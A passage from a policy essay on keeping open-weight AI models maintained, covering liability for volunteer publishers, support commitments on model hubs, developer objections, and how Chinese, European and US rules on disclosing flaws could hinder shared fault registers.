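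This protection has a drawback for users. If the maker of the faulty medical model is a volunteer who used little computation, the AI Act's rules for providers may not require anyone to repair it. Making volunteers liable could lead to fewer repairs, because many would stop publishing. It seems better to require the company that sells a model in a medical product to check it, because that company has customers and can pay for tests.

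Five formal commitments would be far too much for a student who uploads a fine-tuned model. A hub could start by requiring a maintenance contact and a support date for the 200 or so most-downloaded models, including popular compressed copies, and label other models "no support promised". A download threshold would miss a dangerous model with few downloads, so the hub would still need to accept fault reports about any model.

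Large developers also have reason to object, because maintaining a free model takes engineers away from the next one. A company may prefer to keep its weights private if publishing them creates years of work. A short, fixed support period is easier to accept than an open-ended duty. Developers could also promise less support for experimental models than for those they recommend to businesses.

Disputes between governments could undermine all five arrangements. A maintainer in another country might keep a Chinese model going if its developer closed, but the Chinese government could forbid the transfer of training materials, and the US government could discourage American companies from using the result. Governments can also penalize companies over how they report flaws. After an Alibaba Cloud engineer reported the Log4j flaw to the project's maintainers in 2021, a Chinese ministry suspended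 a partnership with the company for six months because it had not promptly told the ministry too.

China's rules on software flaws also restrict whom a company may tell abroad before a flaw is public. It is unclear whether those rules cover faults in model weights, but a cautious developer might withhold a report from a foreign register. Separate registers in China, Europe and the United States could use the same file hashes and fault numbers. Each could then copy public entries from the others, so warnings could circulate before the governments agreed on who should run a single list.
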